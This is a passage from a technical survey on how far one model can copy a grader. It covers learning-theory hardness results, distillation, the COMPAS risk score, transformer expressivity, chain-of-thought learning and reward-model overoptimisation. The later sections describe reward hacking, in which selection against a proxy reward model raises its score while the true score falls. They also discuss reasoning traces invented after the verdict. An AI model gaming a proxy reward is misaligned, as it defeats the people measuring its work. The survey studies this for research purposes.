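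Tiegel's construction hides the rule in a single direction. In every other direction, the inputs look like they follow a bell curve. Along the hidden direction, they lie in thin layers that alternate between passing and failing. The layers are arranged so that simple averages, such as the mean and the variance, match those of a bell curve almost exactly. Unless the hidden direction is known, the data look like noise with random labels. Tiegel proves, without relying on unproven assumptions, that for statistical query learners, k tests require either a precision of N^(−k), up to a constant factor in the exponent, or exponentially many queries.

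Nobody has found an efficient learner for intersections of just two halfspaces on arbitrary inputs, or any real evidence that none exists. The problem is NP-hard if the copy must itself be an intersection of a fixed number of halfspaces.

### Networks on bell-curve inputs

Theorists have also studied inputs that are not chosen to make learning hard. In most of this work, each input feature independently follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The learner receives each input with the grader's numerical score, and the copy must predict that score with small squared error.

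The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and only positive weights on their outputs. Each unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. In 2022 it was still unknown whether an efficient learner could copy all such networks. Two preprints from October 2026, *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) and *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026), give polynomial-time algorithms for units without an offset.

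The first algorithm must find the hidden units' directions. Since max(0, z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, it can estimate the linear part of the score and subtract it, which leaves a weighted sum of absolute values. It then picks a random probe direction u and estimates a matrix in which hidden direction w counts in proportion to |w · u|^(2p). Suppose two directions have equal output weights, and |w · u| is 0.6 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With p = 10, the first counts 38 times as much as the second, so the matrix's leading eigenvector points nearly along the first. Many probes give rough candidates, which the algorithm refines and prunes. Finally, it fits the output weights by regression.

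Zheng's method also works when the grader's scores are noisy, and even when no positive network describes them exactly. In the second case the guarantee is weak, because it multiplies the squared mismatch by a factor that grows like k³ for k hidden units. With ten hidden units, the factor is 1,000 before constants and logarithms.

Positive weights matter because a positive sum of ReLUs is always convex, so it can't rise and fall repeatedly. A network that also has negative weights can produce a wave along a hidden direction. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that such periodic networks are hard to learn if the scores include even a polynomially small amount of Gaussian noise. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a relative of the lattice problems, is hard. Networks with mixed signs are easier to learn when their hidden units' weights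 are non-degenerate, which roughly means that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) lists several efficient methods for that case.

A second hidden layer makes copying hard even without noise. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) start from a grader on bits that is already hard to copy, such as a parity, and convert it into a network on Gaussian inputs. The network treats each positive feature as a 1 and each negative one as a 0. Because its weights have limited size, it can't switch abruptly at zero, so features close to zero give values between 0 and 1. Extra units detect these cases and force the score to zero.

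Anyone with labelled bit strings can turn them into examples for the new network by attaching random sizes to the signs and computing the score from the original label. An algorithm that learns the network would therefore also learn the original grader. Daniely and Vardi devised this conversion for networks with three hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues made it efficient enough to work for two.

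They use parities to prove that every statistical query learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise answers. Their hardness result for learners of all kinds depends on the assumption that learning with rounding is hard. In that problem, each label is the product of the input and a secret vector, reduced to a remainder and then rounded. Both results concern copies with a squared error below an inverse polynomial in the number of features, so a rougher copy may still be possible.

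Chen and colleagues rule out copying networks of some greater constant depth to within even a small constant error, including when the learner can query the score at any point. But an efficient query method can copy every network with one hidden layer.

| Grader | Inputs | Can an efficient learner copy it? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than about log log N halfspaces | specially built | no | lattice problems take exponential time |
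| One hidden layer, positive output weights, no offsets | Gaussian | yes | none |
| One hidden layer, mixed signs, slightly noisy scores | Gaussian | no | continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Two hidden layers, exact scores | Gaussian | no, at very small error | learning with rounding is hard |
| Some greater constant depth, with queries | Gaussian | no | learning with errors or a Diffie-Hellman problem is hard |

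The hard networks in the table have weights designed to carry out a cipher, a parity or something similar. Real networks have less contrived weights, so these results may not apply to them. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) drew the weights of a network with one hidden layer at random. They proved that no efficient learner is guaranteed to succeed for most such networks on every distribution of inputs. This result still allows the inputs to be specially chosen. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely (2023) kept the Gaussian inputs and added random noise to the weights of a network with two hidden layers. Copying remains hard if local pseudorandom generators exist, meaning generators in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. However, the noise is added to weights that were chosen to make the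 network hard to copy.

Hard graders are common within the families these proofs construct, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes of cryptographic proofs in general. But none of the proofs shows that training on human ratings or safety labels would produce a grader in such a family. The tree-network paper regards the worst-case results as clearly unrealistic for practice, and infers that practical targets share some property that makes them learnable. Nobody has yet identified that property precisely enough to check whether a given grader has it.

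Gradient descent produced the grader, so there is some reason to hope it can also produce a copy. But the grader's developer used different labels and perhaps started from a pretrained model, and the person making the copy may have neither.

### Students that could match their teachers

Distillation is the usual way to copy one network with another, with the grader called the teacher and the copy the student. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers, including students with the same architecture as their teachers. These students had the capacity to match their teachers exactly, but their predictions often differed by a surprising amount.

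Stanton and colleagues identified optimisation as a main reason students fail to match their teachers. The students failed to match even on the data used for distillation, so the problem was not only a failure to generalise. Training did recover a close match when a student's starting weights were close enough to the teacher's, which confirmed that a good solution existed. The choice of distillation data also affected the match. Closer agreement with the teacher did not always make a student more accurate, so a developer who reports only a student's accuracy may miss a large difference between its behaviour and the teacher's.

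These experiments are five years old and used image classifiers much smaller than current graders. They show that a shared architecture doesn't guarantee a close match, but they don't establish how closely one language model can match another.

An agreement figure also needs a baseline. Suppose a grader is right on 90% of inputs, and a developer trains a second network on correct labels without consulting the grader. If the second network is also right on 90% and the two err independently, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of inputs. If they tend to err on the same inputs, they agree more often. A copy with 85% agreement may therefore have learned little that is specific to this grader. Agreement on the inputs the grader gets wrong is a better test, because a network trained on correct labels is unlikely to repeat mistakes peculiar to the grader.

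### What a score adds to a verdict

Many graders compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. A student that sees the score, or soft label, can learn much more from each input than one that sees only the verdict. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) traces the practice to 2006 work on replacing a large group of models with a single small one. A 2015 paper popularised training the student to match the group's logits, which are the raw scores before they are converted into probabilities.

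Suppose a grader starts each reply at 0.1, adds 0.5 if the reply greets the customer and adds 0.3 if it cites a source. The grader passes replies that score above 0.5.

| Reply | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | block |
| source only | 0.4 | block |
| greeting only | 0.6 | pass |
| both | 0.9 | pass |

The four verdicts fit the rule "pass if there is a greeting", and nothing in them indicates that sources count. The first three scores are enough to work out all three numbers in the grader's formula. If the company later raises the threshold to 0.8, a student trained on scores can apply the new threshold, while one trained on verdicts will keep passing replies that have only a greeting.

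One verdict carries at most one bit of information. A score with a thousand possible values can carry up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Now suppose the grader has 100 features, and that its 100 weights and starting value can each take a thousand values. Identifying all 101 numbers requires about 1,007 bits, and so at least that many verdicts. With exact scores, 101 replies are enough, provided that their features give independent equations. (A copy that needs only 95% agreement can manage without knowing every weight.)

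Scores also help with graders that vary from run to run. If a grader blocks a message with probability 0.7, estimating that probability to within a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,100 repeated verdicts. A single soft label can report the probability directly.

A grader's score helps a learner most when it changes gradually as individual features change, as in the table above. If the grader computes a parity and outputs only 0.99 or 0.01, the score gives the learner no more information than the verdict. The networks of Chen and colleagues are hard to copy even though the learner sees their exact scores, so access to scores doesn't remove the computational barrier in general.

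### What the weights add

A developer who owns the grader can go further and use its weights. Running the grader itself would then give perfect agreement, but the developer may want a copy that is smaller or that a person can read. Boix-Adserà's PAC-distillation describes this problem. The algorithm receives the grader f, in full, and n random inputs from an unknown distribution D. It must output a copy g from a chosen target class such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

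Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

A PAC-distillation algorithm has to succeed for every grader in the source class and every distribution D. In PAC learning, the algorithm receives only the n inputs and the grader's verdicts on them. A distillation algorithm has the grader and can compute those verdicts itself, so PAC-distillation is never harder than PAC learning with the same two classes.

Copying a grader can be much easier when the grader is a neural network, partly because anyone who has the network can also query it. Whatever the network's architecture, queries let a learner recover a rule that depends on a few hidden features far faster than it could from verdicts on random inputs, as they do with any grader open to queries.

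Access to a network's weights, in addition to queries, can help an auditor turn the network into a small decision tree. With queries alone, this is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions of inputs. (Kushilevitz and Mansour's method for uniform inputs avoids the difficulty because it produces a weighted sum of parities instead of a tree.) Boix-Adserà's algorithm also reads the activations, the outputs of the network's internal units.

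It depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that trained networks encode important features of an input as simple weighted sums of their activations. Let φ(x) be the list of activations on input x. For a function g that is one step of the network's computation, the hypothesis requires weights w, of length at most τ, such that

w · φ(x) = g(x) for every x.

A tree's steps are the paths that start at its root. If a tree first checks for medical advice and then checks whether the source is a shop, one path is "medical advice and a shop". The hypothesis implies that a single weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

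The algorithm first searches for such paths. With 100 features there are 200 possible single conditions, since each feature may be present or absent. For each condition, it trains a linear probe, which is a small model, to detect the condition from the activations. It keeps the conditions that the probes can detect, adds another condition to each, and probes again. This finds every path in the tree, because each longer path extends a shorter one that the network also encodes.

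The search stays manageable because activations of limited size can't encode too many different combinations with short weight vectors. Boix-Adserà proves that at most

2^(3k+4) · τ² · E[‖φ(x)‖²]

combinations of k conditions can qualify. In the second stage, the algorithm estimates how strongly the network favours each verdict on the inputs that satisfy each combination. It then uses dynamic programming, which builds the best large tree from the best smaller ones, to assemble the tree that agrees most often with the network. On uniform inputs the whole procedure takes polynomial time. For other distributions the time also grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

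To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated random trees on 100 features and trained a five-layer network on each, using 100,000 examples for trees of depth two to four and a million for depth five. The algorithm then extracted a tree from each network, keeping a fixed number of the best combinations at every step. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement over five trees.

| Depth | Combinations kept | Agreement | Probes, as a share of all possible |
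|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97% to 100% | 0.02% |

The activations evidently encoded the paths, since the algorithm found them with such a small share of the possible probes. But each network had learned a small tree to begin with. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks also learn functions that no small tree can express, and for those functions the algorithm has no accurate tree to find. Much other research supports the linear representation hypothesis for particular features, but an auditor would have to check that it holds for the steps a given grader uses.

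Distillation can also need far fewer inputs than learning. Boix-Adserà proves this for countable classes of models, meaning classes whose members one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the target class contains arbitrarily good copies of every grader in the source class, a number of inputs proportional to

log(1/δ)/ε

is enough, however large the two classes are.

An example shows why. All possible messages are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, the grader can be any program that passes or blocks each one, and the copy must be a finite list of messages to pass. Someone who has the program can draw m random messages and list every message the program passes, up to the highest number drawn. The copy can then err only on messages with higher numbers, and the chance that those make up more than a share ε of the traffic is at most (1 − ε)^m. With 90 messages, the error is at most 5% with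 99% confidence. Someone who has only the verdicts must choose from a class that can label any finite set of messages in every possible way, so no fixed number of verdicts is enough for every distribution.

The list in this example might be astronomically long. The theorem limits the number of inputs needed but gives no efficient algorithm for finding the copy. It also assumes that the target class contains arbitrarily good copies. If the auditor settles for the best available copy, however poor, some classes need more inputs, and for some no finite number is enough.

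## A grader that runs tests, checks references or reasons at length

Suppose a support bot often tells customers, "Your order has shipped," and a grader checks each message against the company's shipping records. A copy that reads only the message gets the same input every time. If 60% of the messages are true, the copy does best by passing them all, and still disagrees with the grader on 40%. Training the copy on more verdicts doesn't help, even though the grader always gives the same verdict on the same case.

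As with the moderator who consults account histories, the missing information sets a minimum error for the copy, equal to one minus the noise ceiling. Only more information can lower that minimum, and only if it sometimes changes which verdict is more likely. Suppose the copy also learns the age of each order, half the orders are more than a week old, and 90% of the older ones have shipped but only 30% of the newer ones. The copy can now pass messages about older orders and block the rest, for an error of 20%. If those shares were 65% and 55%, it would still pass everything, and its error would stay at 40%.

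Hidden unit tests, which run a program and compare its outputs with expected ones, create a floor on a copy's error only if they change from case to case. If a grader applies the same tests to every solution of one exercise, the verdict depends on the program alone, and the tests are part of the rule to be learned. But suppose a new exercise asks for a function that rounds numbers and doesn't say what to do with 2.5. The hidden tests might require 2 or 3. If both are equally likely, a copy trained without verdicts for this exercise can only guess whether an otherwise correct program will pass. One verdict on such a program would reveal which answer the tests require, and the copy could use it to judge all later ones.

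A copy that can't see the grader's reference answer may or may not lack information it needs. An arithmetic problem contains everything needed to work out the answer, so a copy without the answer key only has more work to do. But if the reference answer to a customer's question comes from shipping records, the copy can't infer it from the question.

### Copying the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a proprietary score that some US courts and agencies have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues tried to copy it using data on fewer than 7,000 people, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. The researchers could not query COMPAS and did not know which features it used.

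Their copy is a sum of separate contributions from features such as age and number of prior offences, and in one version from pairs of features, so a reader can plot each one. They trained a second model of the same form to predict whether people reoffended. Comparing the two suggests where the score departs from the outcomes. Prior offences had a very similar effect in both models, but the copy gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcome model put risk highest among the young. The copy also gave African Americans a higher risk, and white people a lower one, than the outcomes supported.

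These comparisons depend on the accuracy of the copy, which was poor. Its root-mean-square error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If all ten scores were equally common, a copy that always gave the average would have an error of 2.9. A random forest, which can represent much more complex rules, did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

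A flat learning curve like this suggests missing inputs, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for them. Suppose COMPAS used a person's employment history, but the data didn't include it. The copy would then mispredict the scores of people whose employment was unusual for their age and record. If employment also helped to predict reoffending, the outcome model would tend to be wrong about the same people. The test therefore checks whether the two models' errors are correlated.

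For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For three other risk scores, the interval included zero or came very close. One was a simple published formula for predicting weapon possession in police stops, and the copy recovered its three weights exactly.

The test can't detect a feature that the grader uses if that feature is unrelated to the outcome. It can also give a false alarm, because some people may be hard for any model to predict, for instance if the data include few others like them. In this case, the flat learning curve and the failure of every type of copy also suggest that a feature is missing. They weaken the findings about age and race too, since a missing feature that varies with either could explain part of the difference.

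### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A grader may see the same input as the copy but use more computation to judge it. For example, whether a program prints 7 within a million steps depends only on its text, but the obvious way to find out is to run it. A copy that gives its verdict immediately has to reach the same answer with far less computation than a grader that runs the program.

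A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds parallel work but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that this limits a transformer to problems in TC⁰, provided its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far higher than is used in practice.

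Mathematicians have proved that these transformers can compute only functions in TC⁰, but not that TC⁰ is small. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that it might even equal P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Most claims that one pass cannot do a particular polynomial-time computation therefore depend on unproven assumptions about TC⁰. Transformers whose precision stays fixed as inputs grow are an exception. They are limited to a weaker class, AC⁰, and provably cannot decide whether most bits in a long input are 1.

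Suppose a grader follows a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps, and passes the list if the ball ends where it began. A finite automaton with five states can do this by reading the swaps in order. A one-pass transformer cannot simulate every finite automaton on inputs of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ. If the transformer can write down the ball's position after each swap, the task becomes easy, because each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap.

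*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that such written steps let a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token for each step of the machine. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token records one move and one written symbol. To read the current symbol, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, then finds the symbol the machine last wrote there.

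| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute | What it cannot compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ | some finite automata, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ | some finite automata, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| about n | every finite automaton | anything that needs much more than n² time |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P | anything outside P |

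The last two limits are unconditional. The constructions behind the table's positive results use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, and they don't show that training would find the right weights.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even slightly more steps let transformers solve more problems, and their proof relies on no unproven assumptions. For any reasonable step budget r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, some problem can be solved with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with any fixed multiple of r(n).

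Their proof starts from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other with limited overhead, so the theorem implies that transformers can solve more problems in r(n)⁹ steps than in r(n). To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose that raising the limit from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε) steps adds no solvable problems. They then take a problem that needs r(n)^(1+2ε) steps and pad its inputs with filler. The same number of steps is now a smaller power of the input length, so by assumption a transformer can solve the padded problem in fewer steps. A transformer that writes the filler itself can then solve the original problem in fewer steps too. Raising the limit to r(n)^(1+2ε) would therefore add nothing either, and repeating the argument up to r(n)⁹ contradicts the first result.

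A grader with a larger step budget can therefore follow rules that no transformer with a smaller one can reproduce on every input, but this doesn't limit how often the two agree. Suppose 70% of submitted programs contain obvious faults, and the rest pass or fail equally often for reasons that only running them would reveal. A copy that recognises the obvious faults and guesses on the rest agrees with the grader 85% of the time. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a developer who caps the length can use a larger network.

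Checking a proof is often easier than running a program because the proof already contains the steps. In a fully formal proof, each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a checker can examine all the lines in parallel. A developer can help a copy of the grader in a similar way by adding a record of the program's execution to the copy's input.

A grader that fits into one pass may still be impossible to learn. Kearns and Valiant proved that some fixed-depth threshold circuits are hard to copy, assuming that certain problems in number theory are hard. These circuits are all in TC⁰.

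### Quick and reasoned verdicts

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, compared short and long verdicts from the same language models. They tested 16 judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Two models produced the answers, and one of them was also a judge. Each judge received the question, the answer and a reference, which was a worked solution if the data set had one and otherwise just the correct answer. It then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In one setting it had 10 tokens for its verdict, and in the other it could reason for up to 8,192 tokens.

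The researchers scored these verdicts against a program that compares each final answer with the key. This program is a grader that checks references, so the judges' accuracy is how often they agree with it, though nobody had trained them on its verdicts. Each figure below is based on 64,824 judgments.

| Judge | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% |
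| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55% | 87.17% |

Three of the 16 models always reason before answering, so only 13 could be tested with both quick and long verdicts. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 did better with quick verdicts. A judge that is given the reference only has to compare two numbers or formulas, and long reasoning gives it more chances to reject a correct match. Long verdicts worked better for 8 of the 13 on general reasoning. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of common-sense inference. But the judge was given the correct option there too, so it is unclear why ten tokens were too few.

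The quick and reasoning conditions differ in more than the length of the verdict. The quick prompt tells judges to consider only the final answer, and the Qwen3 models used random sampling when they reasoned but not when they answered quickly. The experiment also leaves out the harder task of judging without a reference, where a judge might have to solve the problem itself.

The accuracy figures also don't show how well a quick verdict can copy a reasoned one. Phi-4 was wrong on 10.45% of cases when it gave quick verdicts and 12.83% when it gave reasoned ones. The two sets of verdicts could agree on anywhere from 76.7% of cases, if the errors never overlapped, to 97.6%, if every quick error was also a reasoned error.

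Another part of the study uses no answer key. It compares the small judges' ratings of 80 conversations with 1-to-5 ratings from two much larger models. Phi-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.215 with the larger models' ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version that always reasons first, reached 0.570. Its developers had also given it extra training, so the written reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The sample of 80 conversations is also small.

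### Learning from full traces

A grader that reasons at length may output its steps as well as its verdict. A copy can then learn to write out the steps, which gives it the extra computation and much more to learn from. Parity is the standard example, since a running total shows which features change the total.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, model such a grader as a rule that looks at the text so far and writes the next token. The grader applies the same rule T times, and the last token is its verdict. The complete sequence of T tokens is its trace. One learner sees only inputs and verdicts, while another also sees the traces. Both succeed if their copies predict the final verdict. (*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a single wrong token anywhere in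 the trace counts as an error.)

Suppose a grader reasons for T tokens and its next-token rule comes from a class with VC dimension D. A learner that sees the reasoning traces can reach a given error and confidence with a number of traces proportional to D · log T. A learner that sees only the verdicts may need a number proportional to D · T. Lengthening the reasoning from 10 tokens to 1,000 multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 100. For some classes this gap is unavoidable. For example, there is a class with D = 10 and T = 1,000 where, for any learner given fewer than 5,000 verdicts, some grader leaves the learner with an error of 25% or more at least 80% of the time.

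The difference arises because a learner with m traces sees all mT points at which the grader chose a token. A learner with only verdicts doesn't see what the grader wrote between the input and the verdict, and there are up to 2^T possibilities for each input. If the class contains a limited number of rules, however, the counting formula from the first section applies in both cases, because each next-token rule produces only one verdict rule and longer reasoning does not add candidates.

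The computational gap can remain even then. Suppose that at each step the grader computes a weighted sum of the last d bits and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Each bit written in a trace gives one inequality in the unknown weights. A thousand traces of 200 steps each give 200,000 inequalities, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all. A learner given only the last bit of each trace cannot write down these inequalities, because they depend on bits it was not given.

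Joshi and colleagues prove that no other efficient method can overcome this, assuming that threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn. They show that repeating one weighted sum can reproduce any such circuit if the inputs are suitably expanded, so an efficient method that learned from verdicts alone could learn the circuits too. Yet a number of verdicts proportional to d² contains enough information, however long the traces are.

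The copy gets this advantage by writing out the steps for each new input, which makes it slower to run. A developer who wanted a copy because the grader was slow may lose most of the benefit.

### Traces from several sources

A company's moderators may give the same verdicts but explain them differently. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that these differences can make the explanations useless to an efficient learner, even if every explanation is valid.

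Suppose moderator A passes a message if it clears every test on a hidden list, moderator B passes it if it meets at least one condition on another hidden list, and the two always reach the same verdict. If A explains only its passes, each trace reads "cleared, cleared, cleared". If B explains only its blocks, each trace reads "not met, not met, not met". Anyone who knew the verdicts could have written these traces. The learner would get more information from seeing which test a blocked message failed or which condition a passed message met, but A and B don't explain those verdicts.

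The proof builds such a pair from the lattice-based cipher that Klivans and Sherstov used, whose decryption rule can take either form. If certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, or if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient learner is guaranteed to do better than guessing by any fixed margin, even when each trace is labeled with its author's name. The same rule would be easy to learn from all of A's traces, or from all of B's.

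A second theorem covers traces that come from randomly chosen sources and aren't labeled by source. Learning from the mixture is hard under the same assumptions if the number of sources grows, even very slowly, with the size of the problem. A modest set of traces from any one source would be enough to learn from, however. A developer who pools explanations from several graders should therefore record which grader wrote each one, and have each grader explain a random sample of both passes and blocks.

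The third theorem gives a method that works when the source changes. The learner starts with many plain verdicts and chooses a small batch of cases for one source to explain. It trains a copy on that batch, repeats this with more weight on cases the earlier copies got wrong, and finally combines the copies. A single source must explain each whole batch, but different batches can have different sources. The number of traces per batch does not depend on the target error ε, and the number of batches grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. The number of plain verdicts the learner needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

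These hardness results allow for inputs chosen to defeat the learner, and Joshi, Magen and colleagues acknowledge that critics often find such results unrealistic.

### Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

These theorems only require the traces to come from one learnable step-by-step rule that leads to the grader's verdicts, even if the grader actually reached them another way. For example, a moderator might decide at a glance and fill in a checklist afterwards. If the checklist always gives the moderator's verdict, a copy that learns the checklist will agree with the moderator on every message.

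Invented reasons can fail in two ways. First, they may not determine the verdict, as when a moderator cites rudeness to explain one block but passes equally rude messages. A developer can detect this by checking whether a model can predict the verdicts from the messages and reasons. Second, the reasons may determine the verdict but be impossible to predict. Suppose a grader decides with a secret key, then adds a complaint to every block and a compliment to every pass. The comment reveals the verdict, but a copy has to generate the comment, and choosing between a complaint and a compliment is as hard as predicting the verdict. The developer should therefore also test the finished copy on new messages, where it has to write the reasons itself, and check whether it agrees with the grader more often than a copy trained on verdicts alone.

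## A reward model copied by smaller reward models

Developers can rarely afford enough human verdicts to study how a copy of a group of human graders goes wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a reward model with six billion parameters as the grader, since they could consult it as often as they liked. They called it the gold model, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as the copies.

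All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now old, but later researchers have reused the design with newer models and the central finding has held up. When a developer selects responses that the copy scores highly, the gold score rises at first, but with stronger selection it falls while the copy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

### How much data the copies needed

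A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained the copies on these choices, without the scores. They kept 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing. The labels contained no randomness, so the noise ceiling was 100%.

The copies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A copy gives each response a score, and it turns the scores s₁ and s₂ of a pair into a probability that the gold model prefers the first:

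1/(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))).

The validation loss is the average of −ln q over the test pairs, where q is the probability the copy gave to the gold model's choice. A copy that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, copies of every size did little better than that. The table gives losses averaged over copy sizes. The last column is a conversion that assumes a well-calibrated copy with the same confidence about every pair.

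| Training data | Validation loss | Equivalent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 | 56% |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen four times | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.655 | 64% |

Training on four times as many comparisons substantially raised the gold score of the selected responses, but repeated passes over the same data, which helped some networks learn parities, made no difference to it. Above the threshold, every copy improved with more data, and larger copies generally improved faster. Larger copies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup.

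### Selecting for a high score

The simplest way to use a copy is best-of-n selection. The policy, the model that writes the responses, produces n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the copy scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on the copy's scores.

Researchers measure how far either method moves from the original policy π₀ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π, it is the average of

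ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

over responses y drawn from π, and its unit is the nat. If a policy now always gives a response that it used to give once in 100 attempts, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Suppose a response outranks a share u of the original policy's responses, according to the copy. It wins if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, which makes it n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

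KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The score is zero for the original policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods.

| Method | Gold score | Peak | Back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
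| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | d = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score for best-of-n would peak at 1.25 when n is about 1,400. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

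Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other. At equal copy scores, the two methods' results looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty, which lowers a response's reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

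One of the prompts was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. From ten responses, a copy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 1,000, it chose a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts do not follow the average curve closely, and the gold model also makes errors, which a perfect copy would reproduce.

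Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods show a similar decline at high KL divergence.

### What the coefficients mean

The coefficient α gives the initial rate of improvement under best-of-n. It falls short of the rate at which the copy's own score rises, and Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to selection for noise. Suppose the copy's score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. A response to which the copy gives the score c then has an expected gold score of

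c · Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the error has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the expected gold score is 80% of the copy's score, but it still always rises with harder selection.

A falling gold score therefore needs another explanation, and β measures how strongly it falls. Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mostly from responses unlike any in the training data. For example, a copy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of all the answers it saw. Selection then favours answers so long that extra length no longer helps. β fell smoothly as the copies grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their size. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every copy, so larger copies were better mainly because the gold score started to fall later.

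### Why high agreement does not prevent it

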